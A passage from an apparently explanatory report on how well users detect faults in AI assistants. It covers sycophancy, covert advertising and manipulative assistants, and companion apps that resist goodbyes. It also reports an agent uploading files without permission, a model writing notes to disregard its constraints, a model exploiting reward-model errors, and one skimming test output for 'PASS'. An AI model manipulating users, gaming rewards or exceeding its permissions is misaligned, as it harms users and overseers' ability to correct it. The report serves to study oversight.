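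Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and the researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, first identified any misconception in the student's question and passed it to the chatbot. The researchers instructed only one chatbot to be sycophantic, so the other usually corrected the misconception.

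The students had 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired version the students closed. On average, they closed 49% of it with the less sycophantic chatbot. With the highly sycophantic one, they closed 5%, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. The students asked both chatbots similar proportions of mistaken questions and followed their advice about equally often, but they spent much more time acting on bad advice with the sycophantic chatbot. One student asked about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code, and spent many turns trying to make it work.

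Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the students had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot reinforcing their ideas. Five noticed a difference but put it down to tone, formatting or depth of explanation. The other 12 noticed none. Students who used chatbots more often or knew more about machine learning were no better at noticing.

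Some students blamed themselves for the difference. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were irrelevant or uninformed. Another believed it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked an open question. They were partly right, since the sycophantic chatbot was responding to their mistakes, but the other chatbot corrected similar mistakes.

The students had fewer cues than the Reddit users, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Reddit study. The researchers designed the two chatbots to differ in how far they agreed with mistakes, not in how much they flattered. Both gave similarly accurate answers when a question contained no misconception, so the difference appeared mainly when a student was wrong and least able to see it. The startup founder on Reddit, by contrast, knew the ideas were bad before asking. Half of the students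 said in interviews that chatbots in everyday life gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with them, so many of those who missed the sycophancy in the experiment knew that it existed.

The study is small and probably overstates the harm in ordinary use. The researchers encouraged students to ask about their own theories, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots had behaved alike when people only asked what was wrong with the code. The less sycophantic chatbot also received hints based on the solutions, which most assistants wouldn't have. But the pilot result supports the Reddit users who recommended neutral questions, since an assistant can't agree with a theory that the user hasn't revealed.

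### Advertisements in the answer

An assistant can also steer people towards what someone else wants, such as a sale. Tang and colleagues randomly gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, with unlabelled advertisements, or with advertisements marked by a "Sponsored" link below the answer. In the groups with advertisements, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some assumed that the chatbot mentioned companies because they were popular, and others took the links for references.

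About half of the people who received answers with the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only four clicked on it. Around 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. Participants were most likely to object when a product was out of place, as when one person found that the chatbot had put the design tool Canva into their cover letter. A recommendation for an online course is harder to question when the user has asked how to learn something.

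A larger experiment measured how much such steering changes people's choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. The software displayed books and randomly marked one in five of them as sponsored, so people choosing freely should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Users in ordinary conversations don't have this baseline to compare their choices against.

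Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books first. The rest talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they identified the books the system had favoured. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero for accuracy.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming favoured books |
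|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot displayed them first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 39 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book when they used a persuasive chatbot instead of the search page. Yet only 22% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 15% did when its aim was hidden. Most people therefore did not suspect bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

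The labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one. The 35.1% may also understate what people saw, because someone who had read "Sponsored" beside a book might not have thought of the chatbot's advice as biased.

The chatbots' wording helps explain why so few people noticed. The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but the techniques most closely associated with a sale were warnings about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. Readers are more likely to notice gushing praise than to notice that a book they would have preferred got one dull sentence, especially if they have never heard of that book.

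### Advice with a hidden aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied steering that affects beliefs. They had 488 people ask an assistant for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing people who asked about managing money towards high-risk investments. Participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

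About half of the participants talked to the assistant with no warning. On average, their ratings moved 15.3 points towards its hidden aim. They rated its advice as slightly biased (4.30 out of 7) but still tended to trust its intentions (5.02 out of 7). People can apparently sense that advice leans one way and still believe that the adviser means well.

After the assistant's third reply, the other participants saw a notice that the assistant might be manipulative. They also saw labels on any reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could open the reply to see the relevant words and the aim they might serve. Their beliefs moved only 3.3 points, and their trust in the assistant's intentions was 3.51.

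People can therefore resist much of this influence once somebody points it out. But both groups talked to a manipulative assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the same warnings would make people distrust an honest one. The labels were also based on unusually good information, the assistant's own record of the tactic it had planned to use. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, as a user would have to, two of them agreed only moderately with each other about 100 replies, and a language model barely agreed with either.

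Earlier experiments had also found that assistants with hidden aims can sway users' choices. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which participants moved towards harmful options after talking to manipulative assistants.

Looking out for familiar tactics may not help much either. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to conversations between assistants and 1,035 people. The results did not match how much people's beliefs had changed. A calm, one-sided answer may change someone's mind when obvious guilt-tripping would not.

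### When a companion app doesn't want the user to leave

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, they used GPT-4o to play the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye.

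In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, never used one. This suggests the behaviour is avoidable, but it doesn't show that the other companies planned it. On three of the apps, the researchers chose from popular characters, whose creators may have written them to be possessive. A model that has learned from fiction could also imitate clingy partners without anyone asking it to.

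The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion app for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Everyone in a group received the same reply and could then leave or continue. Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| The companion's reply to a goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Objected, among those who kept talking | Intention to stop using the app |
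|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | Not measured | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 4% | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 6% | 48 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.5 | 11% | 60 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for her | 0.9 | 21% | 70 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm to stop her | 1.6 | 33% | 74 |

The hint of something left unsaid kept people talking longest and drew almost no complaints. It worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship. When asked, people who read the exchange rated this reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to leave the app. People can recognise a tactic without resenting it, so companies that watch only for complaints would hear about the needy and aggressive replies and mostly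 miss this one.

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed longer, but enjoyment did not. Of those who kept talking, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". The setting may have encouraged this politeness, since the researchers told people when to say goodbye and paid them to take part.

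After the experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit, and other participants replied that theirs had also been clingy or possessive. They could compare messages because the researchers had sent many people the same sentence, which real companion apps don't usually do.

### Favourable ratings at the time

Users often give harmful conversations good ratings. In a study by Bo and colleagues, 24 students gave two chatbots similar scores for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, even though the more sycophantic one had barely helped them. The students did notice some of the effects, since they rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and improving the program. With so few students, the study could have missed small differences in the other scores.

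Correcting a user can lower an assistant's rating. One student believed that a program wasn't overfitting, which means learning its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly explained that the program was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed.

Tang and colleagues found that people who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertisements. Ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled.

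A conversation can also please someone while leaving her less able to judge or act for herself. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's hidden aims came from a list that included making people depend on it and getting them to give up private data. Most unwarned participants still thought well of its intentions. A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and others, cited by Noshin and colleagues, found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair their relationships and more dependent on the AI.

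People often change their minds about an assistant's advice when they learn more about it. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the advice lower after the researchers revealed the assistant's aim. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, then offered the choice again after revealing which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. But most of those who had first chosen to keep their book still kept it, so some had probably been steered to a book they were happy with.

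The timing of ratings matters because developers learn from them. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up records how an answer seemed before the user had tried the advice. One Reddit user was certain that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, then gave it up after learning that the praise was unreliable. Before learning this, the user would probably have rated the conversations very highly.

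### People who want affirmation

Some users know that an assistant is affirming them and want it to. Those who defended this behaviour on r/ChatGPT included trauma survivors in recovery, people with low self-esteem and people with few friends. Some said that ChatGPT's encouragement had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. A mental health practitioner who had supported people with severe depression and trauma described its validation as healing.

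These users aren't necessarily being manipulated. Someone who asks for comfort and gets it can see how the assistant is influencing her. Telling her she has been fooled would be another way of dismissing what she knows about her own experience. Critics on the same forum often judged other people's conversations without seeing them.

But an assistant can comfort people without agreeing with them. One defender compared ChatGPT's behaviour to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. A therapist can accept a person without endorsing her belief that all her friends are against her, and an assistant can acknowledge that someone is frightened without agreeing that a harmless symptom is dangerous. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and then offered more, which kept the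 anxiety going.

The posts can't show how often affirmation helps, because they record how people felt and the researchers did not follow anyone's health or relationships. Other users worried that constant validation encouraged people to cut off friends who disagreed with them. Someone who did so might report feeling much better, at least for a while. Noshin and colleagues conclude that assistants should vary their agreeableness with the situation and be more willing to raise concerns when health or safety is at stake.

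About 8% of the Reddit discussion concerned custom instructions and prompts for reducing sycophancy, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. Such instructions may produce useful objections, but an assistant that criticises on request could still be telling the user what she wants to hear. She can check by submitting something she knows is sound. If the assistant finds just as many faults in it, the instructions have changed its tone without making its judgement more reliable.

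### Which cues people catch and which they miss

People are best at catching cues they can judge without knowing the right answer. They notice gushing praise, a companion chatbot that begs them to stay, a brand name in a cover letter, and an assistant that contradicts itself or supports an idea they know is bad. They often miss agreement with their own mistakes, faint praise for the alternatives, and advice that consistently favors one side, because these look like ordinary help unless they know what a better answer would be.

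Judging an assistant by its tone is risky. Several students in Bo and colleagues' study treated a cheerful, agreeable manner as a warning sign, and one said they would rather the chatbot were rude. This suspicion could protect them from crude flattery, but it could also make them trust a curt assistant that is wrong. If developers removed the compliments but the assistant still agreed with mistakes just as often, users might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.

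Even people who know that an assistant may be manipulating them rarely question its motives. Smith and colleagues examined all 1,927 messages from the participants who received warnings. In 40.5% of the messages people carried on, and in 28.4% they disputed the content of the advice. They questioned the assistant's motives in only 4.6%.

Users who disputed the content more often tended to move slightly less towards the hidden aim, while questioning motives was not reliably linked to which way people moved. These correlations are weak, and people who already disagreed with the assistant may have argued more. But the results suggest that users can protect themselves by asking whether the advice is right, even if they never work out why the assistant gave it.

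## Which assistant faults can users find, and which can they not?

A user who rejects an assistant's bad advice protects herself, but the assistant may give the same advice to the next person unless its developer finds the fault. Since 2025, companies have confirmed several faults that users complained about. Their explanations let readers compare what users noticed with what had gone wrong, although outsiders can check only parts of those explanations.

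### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published a detailed explanation on May 2.

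Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem before users did. They said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its other tests gave good results. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI released it largely because of their reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

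The trial recorded ratings, choices between pairs of answers and how people used the model, none of which would reveal flattery that people enjoyed. The full release also reached far more people, as ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 10,000 recognised the flattery and complained, a trial with 10,000 people would produce about one complaint and the full release about 50,000.

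Some users tested the new version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing a Bloomberg report, describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT wrote them, though a good assistant would have refused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the flattery violated OpenAI's published rules for its models.

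A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had got the updated model to output its system prompt. He compared it with the prompt OpenAI used after the rollback and found differences that might have produced the flattery. But OpenAI attributed the flattery mainly to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' ratings, which had together weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Outsiders can sometimes extract a prompt but not a training reward, so they may blame the prompt for a fault that began in training.

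### Grok's unprompted politics

On May 14, 2025, a baseball podcast's X account asked Grok about a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa. It kept bringing up "white genocide" for several hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

Users hardly needed to test anything. An answer about South Africa clearly had nothing to do with a question about baseball, and Grok replied in public, so other people could see the same fault. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to notice, because users might have taken the slanted answers for Grok's usual answers on the subject.

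xAI explained the episode the following night, as Gizmodo reported. It said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. This confirmed what users had seen and gave a technical cause, but not who had made the change or why. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Grok had questioned the accepted number of Holocaust deaths as well, and xAI had not said whether the May change was responsible.

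When a user asked Grok why its replies were disappearing, it answered that X's moderation policies probably played a role but that the reason was unclear, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. This answer was a guess, like other statements that assistants make about themselves.

xAI published Grok's system prompts and promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publication lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, provided the published prompts match the ones in use. It did not prevent further trouble. In July Grok praised Hitler, and xAI took it offline for a time, as PolitiFact reported.

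### Claude's uneven decline

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's assistant Claude reported that its answers had got worse. At first the reports looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that ran its models. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two interfered with how the models chose their words.

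*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, reports that the routing bug began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on August 29 made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

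When one message went to the wrong server, the user's next messages usually went there too. One programmer could therefore have had repeated problems in an afternoon while a colleague had none. The programmer's complaint and the colleague's reply that Claude was working normally would both have been accurate.

Users noticed the decline in Claude's performance before Anthropic's tests detected it. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A user who complained on a forum without submitting the conversation might have alerted Anthropic to a problem but given its engineers nothing to examine.

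On September 9, five weeks after the first bug began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found and fixed two bugs, and thanked users for their detailed reports. It published its full explanation on September 17.

Anthropic also denied that it ever lowered quality because of heavy demand, and the bugs can explain the complaints without such a policy. By the company's account, users who suspected deliberate cost-cutting were right that quality had fallen but wrong about the cause. They had no way to check the cause themselves.

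### A second round of complaints about Claude

Users of Claude Code complained again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- **Less thinking by default:** On March 4 Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned before answering, because long delays could make the program look frozen. It reversed the change on April 7.
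- **Lost reasoning:** On March 26 it tried to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- **Shorter answers:** On April 16 it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later included one that showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

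Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through staff use or tests. Two unrelated experiments made the lost-reasoning bug harder to reproduce inside the company. The company credited the solution to users who had sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples.

Some users had complained separately that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the lost-reasoning bug caused this too, because it stopped the system from reusing stored work. Users had noticed both problems, but nothing on their screens linked them.

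Anthropic said that it never intentionally degraded its models, but it had deliberately chosen a default setting for Claude Code that was slightly less intelligent in its own tests, and had told users so in the program. Both can be true, because the model stayed the same while Claude Code made less use of it. As in the dispute over shadowbanning, the company and its users were describing different things. Anthropic was talking about its models, and the people who said that Claude Code had got worse were right about the product they were using.

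### Switching models in mid-conversation

On September 27, 2025, a user posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was passing some messages to a different model from the one selected. Lex investigated this the next day using 48 exchanges with ChatGPT (*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, 2025). The technical data accompanying some answers included the name of the model that wrote them, "gpt-5-chat-safety". This was stronger evidence than a change in tone because it did not depend on anyone's impression of the answers.

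Lex also compared two similar requests. The selected model answered when the user simply asked ChatGPT to condense its last reply, but the safety model answered when the user praised ChatGPT and called it "Nexus" before asking it to condense a reply. Lex concluded that personal or emotional language triggered the switch.

The comparison supports that idea but doesn't establish it. The second request added both praise and a name, and the system might also have reacted to something earlier in the conversation. Lex could have told these explanations apart by starting new conversations, adding only the praise in some and only the name in others, and repeating each test several times.

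OpenAI confirmed the switching on September 28. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the company was testing a system that could send individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to another model, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had announced such a system earlier that month, but only for moments of "acute distress". That announcement described a narrower use than the one users found.

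Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying customers objected that they could not turn the system off and that it wasn't clear when it switched models. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user wrote that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" while GPT-5 was answering. Lex suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer law. The technical data could support the claim about switching, but not conclusions about OpenAI's motives or legal liability.

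Users who knew about the switching still could not explain every strange answer. One customer complained in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that ChatGPT refused to discuss their appearance in photographs. OpenAI's support staff blamed the safety system, while the customer suspected a bug that the company didn't know about, and either could have caused the refusal.

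### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal habits in its answers. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

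OpenAI did not think this especially alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed many more of the creatures. The company then compared groups of answers and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

Next, OpenAI examined answers the model produced during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks that using the model's own answers as training examples can reinforce a habit in this way.

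Users helped start the investigation, but they could not have found this cause. Someone who tried several personalities might have connected the goblins with the Nerdy one, but would not have seen the reward or known why the creatures also appeared elsewhere.

Even OpenAI found the cause too late to keep the habit out of its next model, GPT-5.5, which had already started training. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but it still had to tell GPT-5.5 to avoid the creatures in the model's instructions for the programming tool Codex.

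The goblins were mostly harmless, but they show how training for one purpose can produce an unwanted habit in other situations. A slight tendency to agree with users could spread the same way, and it would be much harder to spot because there would be no unusual word to notice.

### Complaints that nobody has settled

Companies don't explain every change that users notice. In August 2026 a TechRadar journalist was discussing a television series with ChatGPT when it used a strong swear word, though the journalist had written nothing stronger than "God damn". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, colleagues had noticed the same change, and a quick search found two Reddit threads about it.

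*ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* (Вильтовский) attributes ChatGPT's swearing to a recent update to OpenAI's rules for its models. By its summary, ChatGPT should avoid swearing by default but may adapt to the conversation. Reddit users suggested that ChatGPT was copying its users or had learned to swear from Reddit. One user replied that they never swore, so it could not be copying them.

Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) noted that the complaints coincided with a new model for free users, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had not confirmed an explanation by August 21. Because the rules and the model changed at about the same time, users can't tell from the date the swearing began which change was responsible. A better test would be to run the same conversation several times on both the old and new models.

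That month some Grok users received paragraphs of unrelated words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) quotes the company as calling the gibberish a "rare temporary generation glitch" and saying that its status page showed no incidents. Some users reported that the gibberish continued after they refreshed the page. The news site TechCrunch could not reproduce it. The users' screenshots were good evidence that something had gone wrong, and TechCrunch's failure to reproduce a rare fault is only weak evidence against that. But calling the fault a "glitch" does not identify a cause, so users could not check the company's explanation.

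Broad complaints about quality are the hardest to settle. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and some users on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, soon called it worse than its predecessor, while others defended it. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects the complaints, but a blog devoted to the drawbacks of AI is unreliable evidence of how common they were.

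In a more specific complaint, a user said that one of Anthropic's Opus models had run a set of software tests and searched the results for the word "PASS", missing the tests that had failed. Anyone with a record of the session could check that, but checking whether the model had "gotten worse" would require running the same task many times on the old and new versions.

### How long an explanation took

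The table shows how long each company took to publish an explanation in the confirmed cases.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's politics, 2025 | Users on X | Less than 2 days after the prompt changed |
| ChatGPT's model switching, 2025 | Users | 1 day after they publicised it |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | OpenAI's testers, then users | 8 days after the release began |
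| Claude's decline, 2025 | Users | 43 days after the first bug began |
| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | Users | 50 days after the first change |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Users and an OpenAI researcher | About 5 months after the first complaints |

The three faults that were explained most quickly were easy for people to demonstrate. Grok changed the subject in public, ChatGPT's safety model appeared by name in the technical data, and GPT-4o's flattery was widespread. The bugs in Claude took longer to explain because they affected only some people and several overlapped. The goblins were easy to see, but OpenAI did not regard them as urgent.

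Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and a company's willingness to explain itself also affects the time. The table includes only faults that a company eventually confirmed. It leaves out complaints that companies ignored and faults that nobody noticed, because they have no date to list.

### Behaviour that conversations do not reveal

In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. According to *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026), the company found all six during training or evaluation. In one, an unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for the user) uploaded files to the internet without asking permission, in order to obtain a citation.

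A user could easily have missed either behaviour. She would see the research model's answer but not necessarily its notes, and the agent would have given her the citation she wanted. She would discover the upload only if she had a record of what the agent did and a reason to read it.

Outsiders found one case that OpenAI had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Somebody had deleted the pages, but the researchers reconstructed them from the wiki's edit history. The day after they published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

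The posts were publicly visible and far outnumbered everything else the site had received in a decade, but hardly anyone used the site. The researchers found them by examining a public record rather than by talking to an assistant. People outside a conversation may therefore notice what an agent does more easily than the person who gave it the task.

Other faults can escape users because they appear only under certain conditions and are hard to reproduce. The lost-reasoning bug in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A programmer who opened a new session to show it to a colleague would have seen nothing wrong. An assistant that gave worse advice only on one subject, or only to people who seemed unlikely to check, would be just as hard to demonstrate, because nearly everyone who tried to confirm the complaint would get a normal answer.

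### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested how much investigators can learn about a concealed fault. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward models that score answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models supposedly favoured recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

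Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not find it.

Ordinary users have about the same access as the team that failed. They can notice chocolate in a strange recipe, but many things could explain it, including a bad recipe in the training data. To recognise that the chocolate and several seemingly unrelated oddities serve one objective, an investigator needs some idea of what the model learned about rewards. OpenAI likewise traced the goblins by examining the model's training, after users had noticed only its manner.

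The experiment is weak evidence about how much each kind of access helps. Only one team lacked the extra access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The successful teams had both the training data and the model's internals, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. All four teams also knew they were looking for something, whereas most users have no such warning. But users have an advantage in numbers, because millions of them try questions that a small team would not think of.

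### What a billion conversations would reveal

Even with so many users, developers may receive very few reports of a rare fault. The expected number is:

Usable reports = conversations × fault rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

Suppose people have a billion conversations with an assistant, and a fault occurs in one conversation in a million. That makes 1,000 faults. If users notice 5% of them, they will notice 50. If they report 1% of those, the developer can expect half a report on average, and the chance that it receives any is about 39%.

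Users also report faults that did not happen. If users make one mistaken report per million conversations, the developer will receive about 1,000 of them over a billion conversations. A single genuine report would be mixed in with those 1,000.

Only the fault rate changes in the next table. Users still notice 5% of the faults and report 1% of those they notice, and the developer still receives 1,000 mistaken reports.

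| Conversations with the fault | Faults | Noticed | Genuine reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 500 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 125 | 8,000,000 | 400,000 | 4,000 |

The number of genuine reports equals the number of mistaken ones only when the fault affects one conversation in 500. The last row uses 0.8%, the share of requests that the Claude routing bug affected when it began. With these assumptions, users would have made many genuine reports even then. But Anthropic's tests missed the problem, and its staff at first attributed the complaints to normal variation, so receiving many reports does not guarantee a quick diagnosis.

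Doubling any factor in the formula doubles the number of genuine reports. The fault rate matters most because it varies so widely. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 125 is 8,000 times as common as one that occurs in one in a million. Noticing can rise at most 20-fold, from 5% to 100%, and reporting 100-fold, from 1% to 100%. Even if users noticed and reported every one-in-a-million fault, the developer would have 1,000 genuine reports and 1,000 mistaken ones.

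More conversations don't make genuine reports easier to pick out, because they also produce more mistaken reports. With ten billion conversations, the developer could expect five genuine reports and 10,000 mistaken ones. If a new complaint button led ten times as many people to report both real and imagined faults, the proportion of genuine reports would also stay the same.

The calculation treats all reports alike, so it can overstate how hard the developer's task is. Fifty people who describe the same strange behaviour will stand out if the 1,000 mistaken reports concern hundreds of different things. But mistaken reports can resemble one another, especially after a rumour spreads. Section 9 covers what makes a report useful to developers.

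### Faults that people enjoy

Users are less likely to notice a fault that pleases them, and less likely to report it if they do. Suppose the fault is excessive agreement, and users notice it only 0.5% of the time instead of 5%. Those who notice may not mind, so suppose 0.1% of them report it instead of 1%. Genuine reports would then fall to a hundredth of their earlier number. The fault would have to affect one conversation in five, rather than one in 500, for genuine reports to equal the 1,000 mistaken ones.

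Users in the trial seemed to like the GPT-4o update, but many people later complained about it because its flattery was frequent and sometimes absurd. A milder version, or one that flattered people only when they asked about their relationships, might have drawn few complaints and many favourable ratings.

Correcting a fault that users like can increase complaints. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major updates to ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. In the 30 days after its release, the share of negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. On the Replika forum, the share rose from 13% to 38% after a February 2023 update removed erotic roleplay.

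A developer that judged GPT-5 by these posts could have concluded that reducing sycophancy was a mistake. The posts show that complaints can reflect how much people dislike a change rather than whether it made the assistant less accurate or less honest. GPT-5 also differed from earlier models in other ways, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users, so we can't conclude from the posts that everyone missed the flattery.

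Developers can also look for signs of displeasure in conversations that nobody reports. OpenAI studied millions of conversations and wrote on its alignment blog that those in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for models. The AI systems that reviewed the conversations also found some faults that users did not seem to have noticed.

A user's worsening mood is a useful clue to a violation, but if most conversations go smoothly, a developer that examined only the conversations where the user's mood worsened would miss most violations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, there would be 100 violations where the mood worsened and 950 where it did not. The developer would miss about 90% of the violations, including those that left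 the user satisfied.

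## How can users' suspicions be turned into evidence that developers act on?

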